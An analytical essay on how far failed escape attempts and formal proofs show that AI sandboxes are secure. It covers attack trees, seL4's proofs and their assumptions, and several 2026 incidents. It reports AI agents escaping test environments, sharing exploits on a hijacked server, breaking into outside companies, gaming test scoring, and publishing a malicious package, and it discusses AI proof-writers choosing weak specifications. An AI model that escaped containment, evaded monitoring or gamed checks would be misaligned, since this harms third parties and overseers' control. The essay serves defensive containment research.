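An attacker who tries all three routes succeeds with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.94 × 0.97) = 9.7%. The quickest route takes 25 hours.

If a perfect proof of the isolation software removes the first route, the chance of escape falls only to 8.8%, and the quickest route still takes 25 hours. If the developer instead blocks uploads to every permitted destination, the chance falls to 4.0% and the quickest route takes 40 hours. Such comparisons are probably the best use of an attack tree, because they often hold even when the individual numbers are far off.

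Multiplying probabilities at an AND node works only if the steps are independent. In this tree, the same engineer may have approved the destinations and written the filter. If the filter misses 80% instead of 20% of uploads to a wrongly approved destination, the chance for that route rises from 6% to 24%, and the total rises to 27%.

A missing branch is harder to notice. The tree has no branch for an environment that somebody connects to the internet by mistake, as happened in the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. If that route has a 5% chance of letting the file out, the real total is 14.2%, but an analyst who left it out would get 9.7% without making any arithmetic error. Splitting the existing branches into finer steps would make the tree look more thorough without adding the missing one.

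Analysts can add a branch to an attack tree for "anything else", much as the Air France search team allowed for reasons unknown to them. But they can't work out how likely that branch is from the rest of the tree. For that they need a track record, such as how often past escapes followed a route that somebody had identified beforehand.

### Listing the routes

The branches usually come from a threat model. Analysts draw the system's components, the connections between them, and the boundaries where trust changes, then ask the same questions about every connection. Microsoft's STRIDE checklist, for example, covers six kinds of threat: impersonation, tampering, denying an action afterwards, leaking information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. Applying it to a sandbox with eight connections produces 48 questions, including some about components that a tester might skip because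 they seem uninteresting.

This procedure is only as complete as the diagram. A connection that nobody meant to make won't be on it.

A threat model also records what the analysts leave out on purpose. For the quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS programme, Klein and colleagues wanted to guarantee that only authenticated commands reached the flight computer, that cryptographic keys stayed secret, and that the camera software couldn't affect the flight. They treated the camera software as already malicious but excluded radio jamming, which seems reasonable because isolating programs from one another can't stop it.

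Exclusions cause more trouble when one team builds on another's work. Researchers showed that a feature of Apple's M1 chips, which guesses what data a program will need next, could leak encryption keys to another program on the same machine. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, replied that such local attacks fell outside their threat model. Gernot Heiser, who helped to develop the seL4 kernel, argues in the blog post *GoFetch: Will people ever learn?* that this exclusion makes OpenSSL unfit for cloud servers, phones and laptops, nearly all of which run some untrusted code. A sandboxed AI agent is also untrusted code. If the software guarding the sandbox uses OpenSSL on the same machine, the containment has this gap too, even if its own threat model doesn't mention it.

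Lists of forbidden commands give some idea of how much people leave out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one that collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub. That paper's researchers had a language model propose ways around each list and tested them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A professional threat model should do better, since many of these lists were probably written quickly and a command often has many equivalent forms. But the result is a good reason to block everything by default and list only what the agent may do. Engineers can compare a short list of permissions with the real machine, although they still have to work out everything each permission allows.

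Rashidi also finds that every enforcement mechanism in the survey depends on an honest policy author, and that none of the papers addresses mistakes in writing the policy.

Comparing two independent threat models gives some evidence of how many routes both have missed. If one analyst lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have listed 23, so about two remain. As with testers, the estimate leaves out any route that neither analyst would ever think of.

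### What the seL4 proofs cover

Formal verification proves a statement about everything a program can do, instead of listing attacks. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which ran on the rebuilt HACMS aircraft. A program running on seL4 can reach an object, such as a region of memory, only if it holds a *capability*, a token that identifies the object and specifies what the program may do with it. Klein and colleagues describe four main results.

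- **Functional correctness.** Everything the kernel's C code can do is something its specification allows. On some processors, the proof extends to the compiled program.
- **Authority confinement.** No component can ever gain more authority than the access policy predicts.
- **Integrity.** No component can change data unless the policy allows it to.
- **Non-interference.** No component can learn anything about another without explicit permission. Roughly, if A has no permitted way to send information to B, then changing A's secrets makes no difference to anything B can observe.

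If an AI agent ran in a virtual machine on seL4, integrity would mean the agent couldn't overwrite the program monitoring it, and non-interference would mean it couldn't read another component's key. Neither property would stop the agent from sending a stolen document through a channel the policy permits, because the kernel enforces the policy whether or not it is a good one.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the results hold:

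| Assumption | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct (on ARM) | The proof covers the C code around them, so an error here could break the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A faulty or altered chip could behave differently |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Mistakes could change how the kernel behaves |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound state | The proof begins only after start-up |
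| The developers identified all the conditions needed for the kernel's own memory access | The proof checker can't tell whether they missed one |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved | A device could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | This is false, and the developers say so |

The last assumption affects only confidentiality. seL4's developers say anyone worried about the proof should worry about these assumptions first, because an error in the machine-checked reasoning is much less likely. If each of the seven had an independent 99% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold would be about 93%. The real chances depend on the machine, and engineers can improve them by checking the assumptions.

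A configuration mistake could also undo the isolation, and a system of the quadcopter's size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities to set up. Klein and colleagues therefore generate the configuration automatically, together with a proof that it matches the design. When they wrote, their proof that the system starts in this configuration covered a precise model of the start-up program but not its code.

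The results also vary between platforms. In slides, NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 began, said the original confidentiality proof did not allow devices to access memory directly or send interrupts. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the confidentiality proof now also covers 64-bit Arm processors. A developer who reads that "seL4 is verified" still has to check which properties hold for the processor and settings in use.

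### A model and a machine

A proof can cover far more cases than escape attempts can test. A small formula with three 32-bit inputs has 2⁹⁶ possible input combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Testing a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years. A proof can cover all of them because it is based on the formula itself, not on trials of individual values.

But the proof covers every input to a *model* of the machine. Testers, however many there are, can try only a tiny fraction of the 8 × 10²⁸ cases, but they try them on the real machine, with its actual firmware, settings and network connections. They can therefore find a connection that somebody left open even if no specification mentions it. More proofs about the same model would not reveal that connection.

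### Where verified systems broke

Verified systems have failed because the specification was wrong, an assumption was false, an important part had no proof, or the verification tools had bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers, for all of these problems and found 16 bugs.

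| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface between verified and unverified code | 11 | Specially written input could pass as a command |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested the wrong condition, so it could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

As part of more than eight months of work, the researchers searched specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the known bugs the researchers analyzed in comparable unverified systems included many protocol errors. So the proofs seem to have worked very well where they applied. But the bugs outside the protocols were serious, and nine of the 11 in the interface code could crash or hang a server. The interface code and other vulnerable components typically came to only a few hundred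 lines.

#### Parts without a proof

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no bugs in its interface code. Verdi had eight such bugs, including some in the unverified code that restores a server after a crash.

The C compiler CompCert shows the same pattern. It has a proof that it translates programs correctly, but in 2011 the proof didn't cover its front end, the part that first reads the program. That year, Csmith's developers reported that their tool, which tests compilers with random C programs, had found more than 300 bugs in 11 compilers over three years. It took only hours to break each commercial compiler they tried. In CompCert, it found six front-end bugs that silently produced wrong code. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

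After that, Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code bugs in the development version of CompCert, though about six years of processor time had gone into testing it. As with the HACMS red team, Csmith's earlier successes make this null result informative. Csmith also concentrates on the middle stages of a compiler, which CompCert's proof covers. It is poor at finding departures from the C language standard, so its failure is weaker evidence about those.

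#### False assumptions

Chapar's algorithm relied on a network that delivers each message exactly once. Its programmers used a standard method of sending messages that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could make old data overwrite new data, although the verified algorithm was doing exactly what its proof promised. (This bug is among the 11 in the interface code, since the interface was supposed to provide the reliable network.)

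The processor attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018 exposed a false assumption on a much larger scale. Two programs that share a processor also share parts such as its cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can time its own memory accesses to infer something about what the other has been doing. Processors also run some instructions before determining whether they are needed. The Spectre attack uses both of these facts to make fragments of harmless code leak secrets.

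seL4's confidentiality theorem had always excluded timing channels, so Spectre didn't disprove it, but anyone who had read the theorem as "secrets cannot leak" was mistaken. Heiser had worked on these channels before Spectre and says the industry did not take them seriously until there was a practical attack. Heiser's proposed defence, time protection, divides up or resets everything that programs share inside the processor. Heiser says complete protection is impossible on contemporary processors because they lack a way to reset some of their internal state, although colleagues at ETH Zurich added one to an open-source design with little overhead. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025), a thesis from November 2025, shows that work on proving seL4's version of the defence was still under way.

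For AI containment, a timing channel that reveals a password could matter more than one that slowly leaks a document, because the agent might be able to use the password to leave through an ordinary connection.

#### Wrong or incomplete specifications

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to switch off its protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't require this protection and didn't think it had to. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, because programmers who use such systems generally expect the protection.

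WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, is a more damaging case. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers published security arguments for this handshake in 2005, and the encryption method had its own proof. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, showed how to trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key. Once they repeat, an attacker can decrypt some traffic without the Wi-Fi password.

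The attack exploits an interaction between the handshake and the encryption that neither analysis had captured. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a white paper by its discoverers, describes the idea as "rather trivial in hindsight". Yet it went unnoticed for more than a decade, and the proofs may have discouraged people from looking.

WPA2 is weaker evidence against machine-checked proof than it first appears, because *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the 2005 arguments as proof sketches. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed an informal fix in 2017 and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, partly by letting the simulated attacker exploit repeated counter values. They used it to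 prove that some of the later fixes block the known attacks and a much larger class of similar ones.

#### Flawed tools

One of IronFleet's tools stopped reading the verifier's output once it found the summary message, so it missed a later warning that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the tool reported that any program was correct, even one containing an obviously false statement. The bug was found only because a separate packaging error had made the prover crash. None of the serious tool bugs was in the core software that reasons about proofs.

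Fonseca and colleagues recommend running the verifier on programs that ought to fail, as a positive control. They also built a tool that disables random pieces of the code and checks whether verification still passes. If it does, the specification probably leaves something out. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 tries, respectively, to rediscover the gap in the specification. A developer using a proof as evidence about containment could publish the results of both checks.

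### Checking sandbox code with a solver

In April 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox during a test, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposed checking the code of AI sandboxes with Z3, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. Blain's tool, COBALT, searches C and C++ code for risky arithmetic, writes each case as a formula, and uses Z3 to check whether any input would make the arithmetic go wrong.

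Suppose a program reserves memory for a number of 16-byte items and stores the total size as a 32-bit number. For 572,662,302 items it needs about 9.2 billion bytes, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The stored value wraps around, like a car's mileage counter, to about 573 million. The program reserves far too little memory, and its next writes can overwrite other data. Z3 finds an example like this automatically. If the programmer limits the number of items to 268,435,455, Z3 proves that the size can't wrap around.

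Blain argues that such a scan would have been expected to catch the flaw behind the Mythos escape if three assumptions hold:

- The sandbox's source code was available in a form that COBALT could read.
- The escape used an arithmetic flaw of this kind, which Anthropic has not confirmed.
- COBALT's patterns covered that particular flaw.

Blain acknowledges not having seen the sandbox's code. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the scan would have had a one-in-eight chance of preventing the escape. A later passage in the paper describes a specific arithmetic flaw, without qualification, as part of the escape.

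The evidence that COBALT finds real problems is better, though limited. Blain reports findings in four established codebases. The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, merged a fix, although nobody confirmed that the flaw affected security. A maintainer of Mosquitto, a messaging program, acknowledged another finding. For the two NASA projects, Blain records only that reports were filed, which doesn't support the claim that the recipients acknowledged every finding. Blain has not measured how many flaws COBALT misses or how many false alarms it raises on large codebases.

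One of the proofs also shows nothing about the code. To confirm the wolfSSL fix, Blain asked Z3 whether a 32-bit value could exceed the largest possible 32-bit value. The answer is no for any program, fixed or not, so the check could not have failed and provides no evidence that the fix works, though the fix may well be correct. This is the same kind of mistake as the specification check in Chapar that could never fail.

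Even a perfect version of COBALT would cover only a small part of the problem, because its formulas describe short pieces of arithmetic and not the surrounding program. It would not detect an internet connection left open by mistake, or a permitted destination that accepts stolen files. But it runs automatically, so a developer could sensibly use it as one check among several.

### Amazon's proof of its cloud isolation

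Amazon has verified a much larger part of a containment system. Its Nitro Isolation Engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and controls all access to their memory. Earlier verified kernels inspired the project, but this one runs in a major commercial cloud. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it is now available on all of Amazon's Graviton5 servers. Amazon proved properties similar to seL4's: the code matches its specification, and one virtual machine can neither read nor change another's private data.

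Public descriptions differ on how much of the engine the proofs cover. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and said the engine behaves as specified for "all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Becker, Chong and colleagues report about 330,000 lines but say the proofs cover only the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utilities, and part of the error handling. Device management and much of the interrupt handling are still to come. Saidi's account agrees with the abstract on this narrower scope.

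The missing parts matter because devices that can write directly to memory are one of the main threats on seL4's list. The proofs also assume that the hardware is correct, and so is the compiler for Rust, the language the engine is written in. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, so they could check the specification as well as the reasoning.

Verification can also improve a design before anyone attacks it. Engineers verifying a different security module for protected virtual machines had to define exactly what "confidential" meant before they could prove that the module kept data confidential. They discovered a subtle requirement for confidentiality that a comparable module from AMD had overlooked.

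### Whether AI makes proofs cheap

Verified software has stayed small mainly because proofs take so much work. Another of Heiser's posts, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, puts the work of verifying the seL4 kernel at 11 person-years. The often-quoted figure of 20 includes reusable tools and libraries. The kernel's 8,500 lines of code needed 165,000 lines of handwritten proof. Heiser also cites research showing that a proof grows with roughly the square of the size of its specification, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the proof. Splitting a system into four equal, independent parts would cut the total proof to about a quarter, but seL4's parts are too closely connected for that.

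Heiser doubted that automated provers would soon handle anything as complex as seL4, but he was judging conventional solvers, before AI agents began writing long machine-checked proofs. Estimates in person-years are therefore a poor guide to how much work the next verified kernel will take. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an AI's proof can be as trustworthy as a person's.

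Someone still has to decide what to prove. Heiser gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output have the right length and be in ascending order. A program that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will satisfy it. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input still isn't enough, because the program could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Each stronger specification makes the proof harder. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs would have a reason to choose weak specifications, and a person skimming hundreds of thousands of lines might not notice.

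Fonseca and colleagues point out that the correctness of verification tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary. An AI that writes proofs about a containment meant for itself or its successors could be such an adversary, and could deliberately exploit a bug like the one in IronFleet's tool. Somebody independent should therefore write the specification, list the assumptions and run the checker on a machine that the AI can't alter. That takes skilled people, so making proofs easier to produce will probably reduce the total work of verification by less than it reduces the work of proving.

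### How much a proof is worth to an attacker's target

There are reasons beyond the number of cases covered to treat proofs as the stronger evidence. Ten failed campaigns may all have missed the same flaw, but a proof rules out any such flaw within its model. A proof also doesn't weaken as attackers improve, because no amount of skill will find a counterexample to a true theorem. By contrast, this year's testers failing to escape is only weak evidence that next year's AI will fail. The record supports treating proofs as stronger, since long searches found no bugs in the protocols in Fonseca and colleagues' study or in the verified parts of CompCert, but found plenty nearby. A proof's assumptions are also specific enough to check. An engineer can review the 340 lines of assembly code that seL4's proof assumes are correct, but there is no comparable list of what testers failed to consider.

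The opposing argument is that attackers can bypass the proven component and look for a part without a proof, and that publishing the proof's assumptions gives them a list of places to start. Antithesis, which sells software testing and so has an interest in the question, argues that production systems are only as solid as their programmers' assumptions, whatever the formal model guarantees. The failure of Anthropic's home-made network filter fits this argument. Developers who spend their verification budget on the component that was already strongest may gain very little extra security from the proof.

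How much a proof reduces the risk of escape depends mainly on how much of that risk it covers. Suppose flaws in the isolation software account for 70% of the risk, and the proof's assumptions have a 95% chance of holding. The proof then removes about 0.7 × 0.95 = 67% of the risk. If those flaws account for only 10%, it removes 9.5%, and even perfect assumptions would raise that only to 10%. A proof with well-checked assumptions is much better evidence that an agent can't break through a verified kernel than any realistic number of failed attempts. But to judge whether the agent can get out at all, a developer also needs to know what share of the escape routes runs through that kernel, and can't get that number from the proof or the attack tree.

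## Containment failures of 2026 and the step from human to AI attackers

The share of escape routes that run through any one component can only be estimated from experience, and escapes by AI systems in 2026 provided some. Most of these systems escaped through a service their developers had permitted or an internet connection someone had left open by mistake. Developers who rely on human testers need to know whether a person's failure to get past the same boundary would have predicted that an AI would fail too.

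### An escape benchmark that lasted two months

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which a model must escape a container to retrieve a hidden flag. Each of its 18 scenarios has a known type of flaw, such as a careless setting or an unpatched kernel. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, an expert graded each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and two others checked the grades. Scenarios graded 1 or 2 should take less than 30 minutes. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives an estimate of one to two hours for the hardest scenarios.

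Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. The best models escaped easily from careless settings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of their attempts at grade 3, and no model succeeded at grade 4 or 5. Every breakout used a previously disclosed type of flaw.

On those results, a professional was the stronger attacker, so a professional's failure would have been good evidence that the models would fail too. But five failures in a row on one scenario rule out only success rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. The lack of new flaws is also weak evidence, because every scenario offered a known flaw that was probably easier to use. (While the benchmark was in development, models found four ways out that its designers had not intended, including two through default login details.)

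The researchers had to update the paper within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, escaped at least once from all 18 scenarios. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the update changed both the model and the token budget. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding after the model damaged it. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attempt. That is reasonable, but a sponsor who recorded only "no escape" for these attempts would miss the damage and wrongly credit the sandbox with stopping the model.

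AI testers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the barrier. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 scenarios at the outset, and in 92% of its failed attempts it stopped before using up its budget. It escaped in 27% of attempts overall, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. A tester that refuses or gives up cannot reveal weaknesses in the barrier, so sponsors who use AI testers need to read the transcripts before counting a failed escape as evidence of the barrier's strength.

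The experts estimated their grades rather than timing real people. If the grades are roughly right, the benchmark shows that models now match what a professional can do in an afternoon. It contains no flaws that professionals miss, so it can't test whether models would find them.

### How models left OpenAI's test environment

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal OpenAI server running another company's product, and they escaped through that server.

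The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the boundary had been failing for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 8 | An agent with a task it can't complete tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the server |
| June 26 | Agents in a security test gain administrator rights on the server |
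| July 4–6 | The server fails under the agents' traffic. OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the server and blocks the flaws it knows about |
| July 6 | Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server fail |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |

The three attempts on July 6 failed, but agents escaped about 35 hours later, and OpenAI attributes that escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. If the three attempts had been independent, each with a 60% chance of finding any existing route, their failure would have lowered a 50% belief that a route existed to 6%. The attempts probably resembled what had worked before the rebuild, in which case they tested little beyond the repair.

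The isolation around the agents failed as well. On July 9 two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls then blocked one of them from the internet, but it got around the controls through the package server. Formally verifying the isolation software might have prevented the takeover of the virtual machine, but it would not have covered the package server.

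#### What changed between March and July

At least five things differed between the benchmark's first round and the escape from OpenAI.

- **The models.** An internal research model did most of the work in July, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had improved quickly in the meantime. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview's ability a "step-change" over its predecessors.
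- **The budget.** OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.
- **The number of agents.** According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands. About 1,200 of them exchanged findings through the package server, which they had turned into a message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.
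- **The environment.** The benchmark gave one agent a container with a flaw planted in it. OpenAI's agents shared a working service, and many of them had tasks that may have been impossible.
- **Experience.** The research model had trained during the weeks when the package server offered a way onto the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings. The July attackers were therefore not strangers to the boundary, as a hired tester would have been.

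Nobody can say how much each of these contributed. Finding out would take something like testing March's models with July's budget in July's environment, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato caution in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that this was one event, with safeguards deliberately relaxed, and that it supports no conclusion about how often such escapes happen. That seems right, although it was not quite the only escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier OpenAI had described another unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

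### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

That is 6 / 141,006, or about 4 runs in 100,000. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would see nothing with probability

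(1 − 0.0000426)¹⁰⁰ = 99.6%

A developer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

The average is misleading in one respect. The runs did not all carry the same risk, because a configuration mistake had left only some of the test machines connected to the internet. Suppose, for illustration, that only 141 of the runs took place on those machines. The rate there would be 4.3%, and 100 runs would have a 98.7% chance of revealing the problem. In a correctly configured copy, 100 runs would not reveal it, however capable the model was.

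A person would not have needed 100 runs to find this fault, because checking whether a machine can reach an outside address takes minutes. Anthropic says that carefully validating the internet paths beforehand would have helped expose the problem. But the person has to check the machines that the models will use. A three-week escape attempt on a correctly configured copy would have missed this fault, and so would a proof of the isolation software.

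Anthropic's review could miss incidents too. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked. Anthropic now counts four incidents and seven runs. A much wider scan, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Seven runs in about 141,000 would be 5 in 100,000, which hardly changes the calculation, though the newly found transcripts also add to the total number of runs.

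All four incidents happened in environments built by one outside firm, Irregular, which tests models for several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet in Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in an Irregular test in May (Willison, 2026). The four developers' clean records before these disclosures were not independent pieces of evidence, because they all depended partly on Irregular's settings.

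Irregular maintains that this was not a "sandbox escape", and in its own account, which CyberScoop quotes, says internet access was "unintentionally made available". It has a point, since the models did not have to defeat any barrier. The containment still failed, because the barrier that everyone relied on was missing. (A case that UK AISI reported in August is different. Anthropic points out that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so the case is no evidence about containment.)

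### Whether people had tested these boundaries first

Neither OpenAI nor Irregular appears to have disclosed any attempt by a skilled person to get out of its environments before the models did. It would be very useful to know whether anyone tried. OpenAI says it is building on "existing" security validation and red-teaming, but does not describe an earlier human attempt on this environment. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

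These incidents therefore can't count as cases of an AI succeeding after people had failed. A person with two weeks and access to OpenAI's package server might have found the flaw. If somebody did try and found nothing, OpenAI could publish how long they spent and what they examined, which would be better evidence than any now available.

In Gold's CNN report *What went wrong*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the server software knew of the flaw. The maker's ignorance is weak evidence that ordinary review would have missed the flaw, and much weaker evidence that a determined tester would have missed it.

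### Old flaws in software that people had reviewed

The best substitute for a direct comparison is software that many people have already examined. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes what the model found when Anthropic's researchers had it look for unknown flaws. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest that Anthropic reports was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

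SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes the OpenBSD flaw as one that crashes the machine, so it was not a means of escape. The model also found a flaw more relevant to containment, in software that runs virtual machines. It let a program inside a virtual machine corrupt the host's memory.

A single old flaw does not prove that people cannot find it, because some flaws survive by luck. If reviewers had a 10% chance each year of finding any given flaw, about 6% of flaws would survive 27 years. A project that began with many flaws should therefore still have a few of its oldest ones, and any new searcher might find them.

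A model found many of the surviving flaws soon after people began using it to look for them, and SecureWorld mentions thousands of further findings that are awaiting fixes. Luck doesn't explain so many finds so soon. The more likely explanation is that the model searches differently from people, or that it carefully reads code they find too tedious to check. In either case, some flaws that are very hard for people to find are much easier for an AI.

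Anthropic's list, like Hyunwoo Kim's list of virtual machine escapes, records only successes. It does not show how many flaws the model missed that a person would have caught, so it can't establish that AI is better at finding flaws overall. But even if an AI finds fewer flaws than human testers, finding different ones is enough to weaken the evidence from the testers' failed escape attempts.

### One agent against an ordinary virtual machine

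An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits ran a more direct test in the summer of 2026, described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). The engineer gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber the kind of virtual machine they normally used as a sandbox and asked the model to read a file on the host.

By Trail of Bits' count, the agent succeeded against three versions of the setup. In the first, it built an attack from a flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier, and the host froze about an hour into the run. The company counts this as a success, although the agent had not yet read the file. After the engineer installed every available update, the agent escaped through two flaws in a small networking library. Fixes existed for both, but the engineer's version of Linux had not adopted them. Finally, the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source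 code with as few features as possible. The agent escaped again by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

The setup was not especially strong. The engineer ran an older version of Linux with some of the processor's protections switched off. The agent started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, so that a crash wouldn't end the experiment. This arrangement meant that someone had to check its solutions for cheating. Still, a security professional had trusted this sandbox, and it depended on a networking library that the engineer had never heard of.

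The agent then attacked Firecracker, virtual machine software that its designers kept small for security. The agent froze the host but did not escape. It had just escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, which provides a useful control for this null result, although that machine was a weaker target, like the original HACMS helicopter. Trail of Bits concludes that Firecracker is a much harder target but adds that the agent might have succeeded with more time.

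The caution was sensible, because the Linux flaw that Paulos Yibelo's team used to break out of Firecracker in October was years old. It was probably already there in August, although Trail of Bits' setup may not have exposed it.

### How an AI attacker differs from a hired tester

The exploit writers whose records RAND studied took a median of 22 days to turn one known flaw into a reliable tool. Trail of Bits' agent found several flaws and combined them into a working escape in runs of about 12 hours. The exploit writers held their tools to a higher standard, but the gap is large enough that a three-week human campaign may accomplish less than an AI does in a weekend.

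AI attempts are also cheap to repeat. In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, many runs cost about $1. In the university experiment that produced the ARTEMIS results, each human tester cost $2,000, which would pay for 2,000 runs at that price. If each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of the 2,000 escaped.

Copies of one model are not independent, though, because they share the same training and probably the same blind spots. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs, the standard correction makes 2,000 runs count as about three independent ones. This limit applied less to OpenAI's agents because they had different tasks and shared what they learned. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of its first message, and together they sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.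 The containment therefore faced the agents' combined knowledge, while a failed attempt by a human tester working separately reflects only what that person knew.

Specialisation limits models less than people because models have broader knowledge. A human specialist in another area might not have thought to examine the networking library. But a model can still miss flaws despite its broad knowledge. When the benchmark's researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 which flaw to look for, its success rate on hard scenarios roughly doubled, so it had been missing flaws that it was able to exploit. GPT-5 improved very little with the same hints.

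Persistence seems to have mattered most in the escape from OpenAI. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A hired tester given an impossible task eventually reports that and stops, but the agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

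The AI attackers of 2026 often showed poor judgment. Within hours, OpenAI's agents worked out how to produce the answers to their tests, but they assumed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked, though METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The agents were also easy to notice. Their scanning set off an alert on June 27, and a week later their traffic brought down the package server.

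An attacker's poor judgment helps defenders only if they act on the warnings. After the June alert, OpenAI's on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Poor judgment can also open routes that no human campaign would try, because a professional tester would stop to ask first. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic said in July that the model had believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, because in reruns it usually went ahead even when given clearer evidence that the target was real.

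### When a person's failure still counts against an AI

If a person escapes, the developer should assume that a capable AI can too. It is harder to conclude from failed human attempts that an AI would also fail. That conclusion depends on what share of the AI's discoverable escape routes the human testers would have found, and human detection power alone isn't enough to determine that share.

Call that share r. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a route exists that the AI could find. If human testers find no route, that chance falls to (1 − r) / (2 − r). This is 9% if r is 90%, but 44% if r is 20%. In the second case, the developer has learned very little about the AI, even if the testers were excellent at finding other kinds of flaw.

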